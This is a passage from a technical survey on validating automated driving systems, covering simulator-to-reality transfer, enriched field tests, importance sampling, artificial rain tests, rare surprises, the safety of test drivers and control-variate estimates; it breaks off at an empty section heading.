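Researchers can compare two simulators without a vehicle, so they can use far more scenarios. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and again in a detailed one. They tested two driving systems that research vehicles also use. The verdicts from the two simulators agreed in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

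The car passed most of the scenarios where the simulators agreed. It failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simple simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed one. The paper is inconsistent about the scenarios where the simulators disagreed. According to its text, these were mostly failures that the simple simulator missed, but the error rates in a footnote imply that false alarms were more common.

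Sorokin and colleagues used both simulators to search for dangerous cut-ins by another vehicle. In six searches of two and a half hours each, they tried about 610 scenarios per search in the simple simulator and found no failure that the detailed one confirmed. Searches of the same length in the detailed simulator covered about half as many scenarios but found 129 failures on average. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree, so that the simple one could handle those scenarios. When they took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator with predicted agreement and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the motorway scenarios failed.

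None of this shows that the detailed simulator was right, because the experiment had no physical test to compare it with. An earlier proposal, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), has the same limitation. It combines two simulators as "digital siblings" and compares them with the digital twin of a model car, which is a third simulator. It cites the finding that real and simulated steering angles match to support using the twin, but Stocco and colleagues found that the car's position in the lane did not match.

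If two simulators give different results for a scenario, the difference is a useful warning, and a team can test that scenario on the track first. Matching results are weaker evidence, because two simulators that both leave out lorry spray, for example, will both miss any problem it causes.

### Models of drivers and pedestrians

Simulators contain models of other road users, and some safety assessments also compare the ADS with a model of a competent human driver. If simulated road users brake more readily than real drivers, the simulation misses collisions that the ADS would provoke. A benchmark driver that reacts too slowly makes some collisions appear unavoidable when a real driver would have avoided them.

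A small difference in the reaction time assumed for a model driver can change whether a collision is judged excusable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A model driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. One who reacts in 1 second needs about 28 metres and stops in time. An ADS that hits the pedestrian would be excusable if the standard assumes a 1.5-second reaction, but not if it assumes 1 second.

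To validate such a model, researchers need to know how real drivers react in similar conflicts, including how slowly some react as well as the average. They can't stage near-collisions on a public road with unsuspecting drivers. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain some near-collisions, and driving simulators can produce more, but researchers must then check whether people behave in a simulator as they do in a car. In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 50 studies concern the realism of traffic and 12 that of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Only one of these studies measured how drivers behaved both in a real vehicle and in virtual reality. Many of the others calibrate traffic models against recorded speeds and positions. That is a reasonable test of ordinary driving, but emergency reactions are too rare in such data to affect the fit much.

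In June 2026, Waymo presented ReD, a virtual human driver that it likened to a behavioural crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). Engineers trust a crash dummy because they can compare its response with biomechanical data on the human body, and they use different dummies for different bodies and impacts. A behavioural dummy would likewise have to match the reactions of real drivers in conflicts that its developers had not used to build it, and matching them in cut-ins would not validate it for encounters with pedestrians at night.

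### Predicted and recorded crash reductions

Crash records can test simulated results in a way that track tests cannot. For automatic emergency braking, analysts can simulate past crashes with the system added and count how many it would have prevented. Years later, they can check that estimate against the crash rates of cars with and without the system.

The simulated and real-world crash reductions can differ even if the simulated braking is perfect. Suppose the simulation shows that the system prevents 600 of 1,000 rear-end crashes. If drivers have switched it off, or dirt has blocked its sensor, in a fifth of those situations, the reduction on the road will be 48%, not 60%. The two figures can also agree by chance, such as when the simulation overestimates braking performance but drivers of equipped cars are more careful than average. A convincing comparison would therefore break down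 both figures by speed, light and weather, and analysts would need to publish the prediction before the crash data came in.

Reconstructing crashes is a more limited check. Thirteen studies in the mapping deal with the realism of crash scenarios, and in one of them the researchers rebuilt real crashes in simulation and compared them with the originals. This tests whether a simulator can reproduce a known outcome, not whether it can forecast how many crashes a system will prevent. The mapping lists 26 studies that measure collision rates, but it has no category for studies that compare a forecast reduction with later crash records. Such comparisons belong mainly to road-safety statistics, which is outside the mapping's scope.

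Waymo's crash record is the right kind of outcome data for checking simulation, but the check would also require the company's simulated forecast for the same streets and period.

### Reconstructed and generated worlds

Simulators that rebuild recorded scenes use neural reconstruction, while generative world models create new scenes and predict how they develop. Of the 179 studies in the mapping that try to reduce the reality gap, six use neural reconstruction and 14 use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators.

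Researchers often judge the results by the Fréchet inception distance and similar scores, which 18 of the mapped studies report. An image-recognition network extracts features from real and generated pictures, and the score measures how far apart the two sets of features are. A good score means the generated pictures resemble real ones as a group, but it doesn't show that a particular pedestrian appears at the right distance or that the ADS would brake.

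Developers have published some stronger evidence, such as RealEngine's planning scores and Waabi's comparison of truck paths, but both compare simulation with real drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that matching recorded data doesn't establish that a simulation will match reality once the ADS leaves the recorded path, and seeing what happens then is usually the reason for running the simulation.

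One response to Waymo's announcement of a world model that generates data for several sensors lists properties that developers should test. The scene has to remain correct from new viewpoints, and other road users have to react plausibly. A cyclist who passes behind a van should still exist on the other side. The camera and lidar also have to agree, because a pedestrian who appears only in the camera image would test the system's handling of a sensor conflict that never happened.

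Better images should help most where a system depends on a camera. In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end model car passed every ordinary simulation but failed every real run. It also failed in mixed reality, where it received real images of the room, so a neural reconstruction might have revealed the same weakness. But participants in *In the Driver's Seat* warn that one reconstruction technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, still has difficulty with physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape. Wet roads and dark, wet coats are therefore among the harder things to reconstruct. Better images also will not correct a simulation that gets the braking delay wrong or makes other drivers unrealistically polite.

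### Which results transfer

The experiments with physical vehicles can be set side by side by counting the runs in which simulation and reality gave different verdicts.

| Experiment | Simulated passes that failed in reality | Simulated failures that passed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 1 of 15 | 3 of 8 |
| Chandra Shekar and colleagues, full-size car | 0 of 2 | not tested |
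| Stocco and colleagues, model car | 25 of 86 | not reported |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, model car | 7 of 24 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers chose difficult tests on purpose, so it would be wrong to average these rows or to read them as rates for ordinary driving. Simulation predicted the outcome well when the task was easy or when the result depended on planning and the vehicle's rough path. The Volvo and Monza comparisons also showed that simulated speeds and paths can come close to real ones once engineers have fitted the model to the vehicle.

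Results that depend on perception transferred badly from simulation to the real world, with errors in both directions. Forces near the limits of the tyres and suspension and the exact distance to a pedestrian also transferred badly. A simulated pass is therefore much better evidence about a planner that receives correct information than about a complete car that has to see a pedestrian in the rain.

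The largest gap is in data on failures of current, full-size systems. The mapping calls for shared sets of paired runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail in simulation and in the real world, and that separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. Without them, a developer can't apply a general transfer rate from the literature to its own simulator. It has to measure how well simulated and real results agree for its own vehicle, in the conditions where an error would matter most.

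## How is a field test designed for a rare triggering condition?

A test car may seldom meet the conditions in which a simulation error would matter most. Suppose an ADS's camera has trouble when a cyclist crosses in front of a low sun, and that such a crossing occurs on average once per 100,000 km of ordinary driving. By the zero-failure formula, a team has to drive about 300,000 km to have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once.

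To show with 95% confidence that the ADS handles at least 99% of encounters with the triggering condition, it must complete 299 encounters without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. In ordinary driving, 299 encounters take about 30 million km, which would take ten cars 27 years at 300 km a day each. If the team plans its drives so that the condition occurs 50 times as often, the distance falls to about 600,000 km, and the same ten cars need less than seven months. If the ADS fails once, the requirement rises to 473 encounters in total, or about 950,000 km of these planned drives.

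### What an enriched test measures

A test that deliberately raises exposure (an enriched test) measures only one of the three factors in the risk:

risk = exposure rate × conditional failure probability × severity

In the example, the car meets the condition 10 times per million km. If the ADS fails in 1% of encounters and one failure in five seriously injures the cyclist, there will be 10 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.02 serious injuries per million km, or one per 50 million km. The 299 successes put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but they don't measure the exposure rate, because the team chose how often the car met the condition in the test.

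The exposure rate has to come from ordinary driving, but a human can do the driving. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, point out that simulation doesn't shorten the distance needed to observe rare events, but it lets ordinary cars collect much of the data. They also warn that records of human driving have gaps, because people avoid situations they know are difficult. For example, a driver who takes another street when the sun is in their eyes will record fewer encounters than an ADS that keeps to its route.

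The enriched encounters have to resemble ordinary ones in whatever affects failure. If the team tests only on dry mornings, a perfect record would overstate how well the ADS performs when wet roads add to the glare. The encounters also have to be reasonably independent. A car that passes the same volunteer cyclist 299 times at one crossing on one morning has been tested with only one bicycle at nearly the same sun angle, so the formula for independent trials doesn't apply. As with road mileage, the software has to stay the same throughout.

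The way the team finds its encounters can also bias the result. If engineers search the logs for moments when the ADS detected a cyclist in low sun, they will leave out every cyclist it missed. To find those, they need a separate record, such as video that a person reviews. Encounters in which the safety driver took over should also be included and counted as failures, unless there is good evidence that the ADS would have handled them safely.

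### Routes, weather, tracks and virtual traffic

There are several ways to meet a condition more often, and each adds an assumption of its own.

| Method | Example | What the team newly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose routes, seasons and hours | East–west streets near a school, just after sunrise in winter | Cyclists there behave like cyclists elsewhere in the ODD |
| Wait for forecast weather | Cars on standby for heavy rain | The rain that arrives covers the range the ODD allows |
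| Stage the condition on a proving ground | Sprinklers and a pedestrian dummy | The staged condition affects the sensors as the natural one does |
| Insert virtual road users into a real drive | A simulated cyclist crosses in front of a real car | The inserted data and behaviour are realistic |

Choosing routes and hours can make a predictable condition such as low sun much more frequent in testing, without staging anything. If the sun is low enough for 2 of the 12 hours in which the cars normally drive, driving only in those hours raises exposure sixfold. If a quarter of normal driving is on streets that face the sun, keeping to those streets raises it another fourfold, and choosing streets with twice the usual number of cyclists doubles it again. Together, these choices give 48 times the normal rate if the factors are independent. The true figure will be lower if cyclists avoid those streets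 at sunrise, so the team should count encounters as it drives.

Weather is harder to arrange. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, note that a team cannot schedule real rain or reproduce it at a chosen intensity with the same traffic. In their reference data, a year of outdoor measurement in Zhengzhou, China, yielded a little over 10,000 one-minute samples, or about 170 hours of rain, and the samples cover only intensities up to 20 millimetres per hour. A developer whose ODD includes heavier rain might have to wait much longer or test in a wetter city with different streets.

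A team that stages the triggering condition or uses virtual road users doesn't have to wait for the condition to occur naturally. It can also create encounters that would be unethical to arrange with real people, such as a child running out from behind a parked car.

### Virtual road users around a real truck

Waabi uses the virtual method, which it calls mixed reality testing. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how a truck drives itself along a physical test track while a version of the company's simulator runs on the truck's computer. The simulator alters the lidar and camera data within a few milliseconds, adding vehicles, pedestrians or a construction zone, and passes the result to the driving software. The truck then physically brakes or steers, and the virtual road users react to its movements.

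Urtasun says mixed-reality testing avoids several weaknesses of ordinary track tests. A scene with construction workers, cones and moving traffic takes a crew a long time to prepare, and they can't repeat it exactly for the next software release. Tracks also have few props, and nobody can safely stage a drunk driver heading for the truck. In mixed reality, testers can run one scenario after another without a pause and simulate a head-on collision without injuring anyone. By July 2025, Waabi had used the method as a central part of its testing for more than two years.

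Mixed-reality tests can check assumptions about the truck itself, such as how soon it starts to brake after a detection. The few milliseconds of extra processing hardly matter, since a truck at 100 km/h travels about 14 centimetres in five milliseconds.

The method can't check the lidar's detection distance because the pedestrian is virtual, and virtual rain doesn't wet the track. A well-made dummy is still the better test of an assumption about detection distance because it reflects real laser light. Urtasun calls dummies "fundamentally unrealistic", which is a fair description of how they move.

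Urtasun's article gives no figures on how closely the truck's reactions to virtual road users match its reactions to physical ones. Earlier experiments with a model car offer some evidence of a match, since every test produced as many failures in mixed reality as in the real world, but that car drove slowly around a few obstacles indoors. A developer could check its own system by placing a dummy on the track, repeating the run with a virtual copy, and comparing where the truck starts to brake.

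### Correcting for the extra danger

An enriched test produces more failures than ordinary driving does, so its raw failure rate is too high. If the team knows how much more likely it made each situation, it can correct the rate with a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in ordinary driving ÷ its probability in the test

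The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose 95% of the pedestrians who step out in rain do so in light rain and 5% in heavy rain. A team has the car approach a dummy 200 times, choosing light or heavy rain at random with equal probability, and gets 100 runs in each. The car fails once in light rain and 20 times in heavy rain.

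| Rain | Share in ordinary driving | Share in the test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Heavy | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |

The raw failure rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. The weighted rate is 3.9 out of 200, or just under 2%, which is the team's estimate of the failure rate when pedestrians step out in rain in ordinary driving.

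The single failure in light rain contributes almost as much to the estimate as all 20 in heavy rain. Without it, the estimate would have been 1%. A team that puts nearly all its runs into the worst conditions will learn a lot about those conditions, but a rare failure in common ones can greatly change the overall estimate. The estimate also depends on the 95% and 5% weights, which the team has to measure in ordinary traffic.

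Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate (right on average) only if the test can produce every situation that could cause a failure in ordinary driving. If the team had tested only in heavy rain, weighting the results could not have revealed the failures in light rain.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Traffic is much harder to weight than two kinds of rain, because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds, and a team can't list all the combinations. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when a virtual driver should do something dangerous to a real car (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

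Most of the time, the virtual vehicles behave as drivers do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A run's weight is the product of the weights at each moment. If the network raises the probability of a cut-in at a given moment from the normal 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the run's weight is multiplied by 1/1,000 when the cut-in happens and by about 1.1 when it doesn't.

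Ordinary training fails at this task because crashes are so rare in the data. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful parts. Mcity, the University of Michigan centre that runs one of the study's test tracks, describes this as removing the long spans in which other road users behave as expected and keeping moments such as a driver running a red light. In a simpler trial task, where the network only had to cause crashes, the method discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

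Feng and colleagues first checked the method in simulation, on 400-metre runs along a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 runs in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates and the breakdowns by crash type agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

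The test was shortened by less than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency would suggest, because the weights varied from crash to crash, as they did between light and heavy rain. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough. The variation made the test about ten times as long.

The researchers then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on a 4 km highway track and on Mcity's urban track. The tests reached the same precision after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban track, compared with the 25 million and 21 million runs that ordinary traffic would have required. By the same arithmetic, at least a sixth of the 156 runs, or about 25, must have ended in a virtual crash. That is enough for a rough estimate, but one more crash with a large weight could have changed it considerably.

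The figures for ordinary traffic on the tracks are calculations, since nobody could have driven 20 million runs. Only the simulations, therefore, show that weighted and ordinary results agree. The estimate also applies to real roads only if the model of ordinary traffic is right. In the study, virtual drivers couldn't brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, but real drivers can brake about twice as hard in an emergency. If such braking would make the car hit the vehicle ahead, the test can't produce that crash, and weighting the results can't account for it.

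Feng and colleagues varied only the traffic and the shape of the road. They suggest extending the method to weather by using large-scale data on how often each type of weather occurs. A weather test would also need a way to produce those conditions for real sensors.

### When the rain is artificial

Koopman, Kane and Black argue that proving-ground tests still involve some simulation. When engineers deliberately cause rare events on a track or a road, they say, "those amount to simulation", because the events are staged for the test car. The team therefore also has to check how well props such as dummies and sprinklers represent real conditions.

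Sprinklers often don't deliver the rainfall they are set to. Xia and colleagues cite measurements by the ROADVIEW research project at two European facilities. At the first, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At the second, a setting of 17 produced 19, and a setting of 175 produced 139. A team that tested a lidar at the first facility and reported the setting as the actual rainfall would have overstated the rain, by much more at 50 than at 10.

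Artificial rainfall can also be correct on average but wrong at almost every point in the test area. Xia and colleagues measured one nominal setting, "drizzle", at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, using a laser instrument to record the size and speed of the drops. They compared these with the year of real rain from Zhengzhou and scored the match from 0 to 1. They also pointed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the reflections with recordings made in real rain with the same type of lidar and a dummy at the same distance. The table shows the results for six parallel paths through the artificial rain, with path VI lying between IV and V.

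| Path | Average rain (mm per hour) | Match of the drops | Lidar reflections compared with real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 0.49 | Too many points on the dummy |
| II | 15.8 | 0.23 | At or below the low end of the real range |
| III | 15.2 | 0.25 | At or below the low end of the real range |
| IV | 11.3 | 0.43 | Close to the real range |
| V | 6.4 | 0.69 | Far too many points on the dummy |
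| VI | 8.9 | 0.46 | Close to the real range |

Paths IV and V are only about half a metre apart, yet one received almost twice as much rain as the other. Many of the artificial drops were small and slow, whereas in real rain the drops get larger and faster as the rain gets heavier. Xia and colleagues suggest that the nozzles may break the water into too fine a mist.

The lidar results did not depend simply on the amount of rain or on how realistic the drops were. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar detected the dummy too well, so a team using that path would have overestimated the sensor. On paths II and III, the team would have underestimated it. In an earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, a lidar's view of a target improved when the rain setting rose to 120 millimetres per hour, apparently because the facility had switched nozzles.

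Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which they report best represent real rainfall of 11.5 ± 0.3 and 8.3 ± 0.3 millimetres per hour respectively. Giving those figures in a test report is much more useful than writing "drizzle". But the study covers only one setting at one facility, with one type of lidar and a dummy at 20 metres. Its real-rain data stop at 20 millimetres per hour, while some facilities produce 80 or more, so testers can't yet use the method to check whether the heaviest rain at those facilities is realistic.

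To test the 40-metre assumption, the team also has to produce and measure rain along the whole line between the sensor and the dummy. A laser pulse aimed at a pedestrian 40 metres away passes through 40 metres of rain on the way out and again on the way back. If the sprinklers cover only the last 10 metres, the lidar will perform better than it would in real rain, however realistic the drops are.

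### Conditions nobody has listed

All of these methods require the team to have already identified the condition it wants to test. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) said of both simulation and closed tracks that each "only tests things you have thought of". To find other conditions, a team has to drive in ordinary traffic and notice when something unexpected happens.

Novelty detection software tries to automatically flag sensor data unlike the data the system was trained on. A flag can trigger a test car to save a recording for engineers, or a car in service to slow down or request help. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that automated vehicles will need this ability because no test programme can expose them to every situation.

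A detector for unfamiliar situations remains hard to build. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) calls it "far from a solved problem" because machine learning tends to be overconfident in such situations. Some gaps in training data are easy to overlook. A system trained on dry roads and wet roads may treat a damp road as either one. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. In other cases, every object is familiar and only the combination is new. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but the car should stop and then drive on in the first case and wait in the second. A detector that looks for strange objects would flag neither, so engineers also need reports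 from safety drivers and a human review of ordinary recordings.

Once a team is collecting surprises, it needs a rule for when to stop. An obvious candidate is to stop when new kinds of surprise become rare. Statisticians have a simple estimate for this, known as Good–Turing:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all surprises seen

If a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises, and 40 kinds have appeared exactly once, about 4% of future surprises will be of a kind the team hasn't seen.

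Koopman objects that the world may contain an enormous number of rare surprises, a pattern known as a heavy tail. In the 2018 talk, he compares two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and considers what a billion miles of testing would achieve in each.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
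| Kinds found in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Surprises after engineers fix every kind found | Almost none | One per 1.01 million miles |

In the heavy-tailed world, a billion miles and about a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% safer.

This is a strong argument against driving and fixing as a route to safety, but a weaker one against monitoring the discovery rate. A Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two worlds. After a billion miles in the first world, almost no kind of surprise would have appeared exactly once. In the second, almost every surprise would still be new, so the team would know it had no reason to stop.

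A mixture of the two is more misleading. Suppose the 100 common kinds of surprise exist alongside 100,000 others that each occur once per trillion miles. At first the team finds about 11 new kinds per 10 million miles. After several hundred million miles it has found nearly all the common ones, and the rate has dropped by 90%, to one per 10 million miles, where it stays. If the team stopped testing because of this drop, the car would continue to meet new kinds of surprise at that rate. If one in ten of those surprises killed someone, the car would be about as deadly as a human driver.

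A stopping rule should therefore set a maximum rate of new surprises based on their severity, regardless of how fast the rate has fallen. Showing that the rate is below that maximum again takes many miles. To rule out more than one new kind of surprise per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without finding one. The result also depends on what engineers count as a new kind. If they group raincoats and construction vests under "yellow clothing", the discovery rate falls without the car becoming any safer.

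Surprises don't occur at random either. Koopman, Kane and Black mention Halloween costumes, blizzards and the change to daylight saving time, which can all affect a whole fleet at once. Three summer months without a surprise are weak evidence of how the fleet will handle the first snow. The team also can't assume that each fix works. A repair may introduce a new fault, and passing the old tests rules out only the faults those tests can find. In 2026 Koopman cited the case of a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. Koopman suspects that systems in which one network does most of the driving are harder to correct, but presents this as speculation.

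Koopman doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, and notes that robotaxi companies already rely on remote human assistants when a car may not be able to handle a situation. Waymo's low injury rate supports a more optimistic view, because it shows that, with this human help, the remaining surprises in its current cities have not cancelled out the safety benefit. The rare events in a new city may be different.

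### The danger of the test itself

Public-road tests endanger people who never agreed to take part. If the ADS fails in 1% of encounters with cyclists in low sun, a team that seeks out 299 such encounters should expect about three failures, each of which puts a cyclist at risk unless the safety driver steps in.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a safety case for such tests has to show. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, and must then handle the failure adequately. The failures themselves must also be of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise. The failure rate that other road users experience is a product:

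rate of dangerous failures = failure rate of the ADS × probability that the supervisor doesn't correct a failure

Supervisors tend to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, because people find it hard to stay attentive when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an early version of an ADS fails every 100 km, and an alert supervisor misses one failure in 10,000. A dangerous failure then occurs once per million km. A later version fails only every 10,000 km, but the supervisor has grown used to it and misses one failure in 50. A dangerous failure now occurs every 500,000 km, so the test is twice as dangerous even though the software is better. This is why a company shouldn't relax supervision as its software improves. An enriched test may help a little, since a driver who expects a difficult encounter every hour or two has a reason to watch for it.

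Even an alert safety driver may react too late. If an ADS suddenly swerves towards oncoming traffic with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car moves 1.5 metres sideways in the first second. A driver who needs that second to react will take over with the car already partly in the wrong lane. A team should work through cases like this before relying on a safety driver, and test on a closed track any failure that would develop too quickly for the driver to correct.

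On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Mcity (2019) describes it as the first fatal crash of a prototype designed to drive without human backup within its ODD. The system didn't recognise the object ahead as a pedestrian with a bicycle and couldn't predict where it would be. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman argues that this technical failure was not the point, because the company was operating the vehicle to find defects and should have expected them. The safety driver was there to make them harmless. Koopman's 2018 talk doesn't blame the driver either, because a person watching alone will predictably lose attention at times. A test programme has to keep the driver engaged and make sure that the driver has time to respond and can reliably disengage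 the system.

Koopman is right about what would have protected the pedestrian that night. The technical failure still matters for test design, because a team can stage a dummy pushing a bicycle across a dark road on a proving ground, where a car that misses the detection would hit the dummy instead of a person.

Safety drivers also get hurt during field tests. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, uses US workplace-safety data obtained by the news site TechCrunch to report at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash and sprains, and one Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Zoox drivers said that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard, often for things the system had detected incorrectly.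 According to Estrada (2026), in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, injuries rose as the companies expanded to new cities and drove more test miles. Without mileage figures, nobody can tell whether injuries per mile also rose.

Many pass criteria would miss these injuries. If a simulated car brakes violently for a false detection and hits nothing, it passes a test that only counts collisions, even though the same braking might have hurt someone in the real car. A team can check for this by adding a deceleration limit to the simulated test and comparing it with the real car's deceleration.

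A team can test some assumptions without giving the ADS control of the car. To learn how far away the camera detects cyclists in low sun, the team can have a human drive all 600,000 km while the software runs in the background and logs what it detects. The cyclists then face only the ordinary risk from a human driver. To learn how the car responds to a late detection, the team has to give the ADS control, but it can run that test on a closed track with a virtual cyclist.

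## What can a small number of field tests say about overall risk?

A car that completes 138 field tests without a failure has shown little about its overall risk. By the zero-failure formula, it could still fail in up to about 2% of such situations, at 95% confidence. To learn more from the same tests, a team can simulate many more scenarios, measure how close the car came to a collision, or include the evidence it had before the car went on the road, but each of these adds an assumption.

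### Correcting a small sample with a simulator

The scenarios in a small sample may happen to be easier than normal driving, which makes the average result too good. A simulator can reveal this even if it is inaccurate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a simulator in this way, through a standard statistical technique called control variates. The researchers, from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, start with n paired tests, each with a real result F and a simulated result G for the same scenario. They then simulate k further scenarios that nobody drives. Their estimate of the average real result is

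estimate = average F + β × (average G in the k extra runs − average G in the n pairs)

Here β is roughly how much the real result changes when the simulated result changes by one unit. Its best value is k/(k + n) × covariance(F, G) / variance(G), which the team can calculate from its own data.

Suppose each test measures the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. In the paired tests, the gap averages 5 metres in reality and 6 metres in simulation. In the extra simulated runs, it averages 5.5 metres, so the paired scenarios were somewhat easier than usual. If β is 0.8, the estimated average gap in reality is 5 + 0.8 × (5.5 − 6), or 4.6 metres.

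The simulator in this example overstates the gap by a metre, but that does not bias the estimate. If it overstated every gap by another 2 metres, the two simulated averages would rise to 7.5 and 8 metres, but they would still differ by half a metre and the estimate would still be 4.6. The simulator only has to rank the scenarios in roughly the right order of difficulty. If it can't, β will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the plain average of the real tests.

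The benefit is a smaller variance, which means a narrower confidence interval from the same number of real tests. Compared with the plain average, the variance falls by

k/(k + n) × ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Luo and colleagues tried this on real drives through intersections, which they also rebuilt in a simulator from the recordings. They measured the car's smallest distance to another vehicle. With n = 138, k = 781 and ρ = 0.995, the formula predicts a reduction of 0.85 × 0.99, or about 84%. The measured reduction was 82.9%. Without the simulator, the team would have needed about 807 real drives for an equally precise estimate.

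The correlation was almost perfect, so the reduction was limited by the number of extra simulated runs, which was 781. With 13,800 extra runs, the reduction is predicted to rise to 98%.

The gain depends heavily on the correlation. With the same numbers of runs, the variance would fall by 69% at ρ = 0.9 but by only 21% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the 138 pairs would replace about 175 ordinary tests instead of 807.

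A correlation of 0.995 is probably unusual, because the simulator rebuilt each drive with the same road and traffic, which largely determine how close the nearest vehicle is. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulation, which takes less computation, to estimate the results of closed-loop simulation. At intersections, the correlation was only about 0.43 for the share of runs in which time-to-collision fell below one second. With the 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs they used, the formula gives a variance reduction of at most 13%. In a test of a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in speed was 0.07, and the simulator gave almost no benefit.

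A team can sometimes raise a low correlation by training a model on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the scenario's features. For the robot, this raised the correlation to 0.62. But training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only 6% overall.

Luo and colleagues state two limits that matter a lot for safety. The first is that the scenarios, both driven and simulated, must be a representative sample of the driving the team wants to assess. Suppose the extra simulated runs in the pedestrian example were deliberately difficult and averaged 4.5 metres. The estimate would fall to 3.8 metres even though the car had not changed. A team that chose difficult conditions would first have to reweight its results, as in importance sampling.

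The method is also limited to estimating averages. In the intersection tests, it changed the estimated average distance from 10.6 to 9.6, apparently in metres, and cut the standard error from 1.0 to 0.4. The same average distance can occur with very different collision rates. Using collisions as the result F would not solve this, because if none of the 138 real drives ends in a collision, F is zero every time. Its covariance with G is then zero, which makes β zero, and the method estimates a collision rate of zero. Luo and colleagues suggest extending the method to tail risk, such as the average of the worst 1% of outcomes.

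### Control variates for dangerous test traffic

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimate a crash rate in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. They start with weighted results from dangerous virtual traffic, like that in Feng and colleagues' tests. Choosing the dangerous moves requires a rough prediction of how the car under test will respond, which they get from three simple driver models. If the car responds differently than predicted, the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes imprecise.

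After the tests, the researchers use a regression to find how much of the variation in the weighted results comes from the choice of driver models, and they subtract that part. They know its average in advance, so subtracting it reduces the variance without biasing the estimate.

A regression on every possible combination of decisions would have too many terms. With ten driver models and ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has 10^102 possible combinations. Yang and colleagues therefore use only the few critical moments when the test traffic is made to do something dangerous, which is why they call the control variates "sparse". They group the runs by the number of these moments and fit a separate regression to each group.

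In simulated overtaking, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 121 million runs in ordinary traffic, 6.8 million in the dangerous traffic and about 590,000 after the correction. The correction's reduction, a factor of about 11, was a little lucky. When the researchers reshuffled the results 200 times, the average factor was 6.8. Over a range of settings for the car under test, the average was about ten.

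All of this was done in simulation, with the car represented by a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead, and no test track could host 590,000 runs. The correction is still useful for field tests because it needs no extra driving. A team that has already tested a real car in dangerous virtual traffic could apply it to the existing results, though the regression would be much less stable with only a few hundred runs.

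### From near misses to collisions

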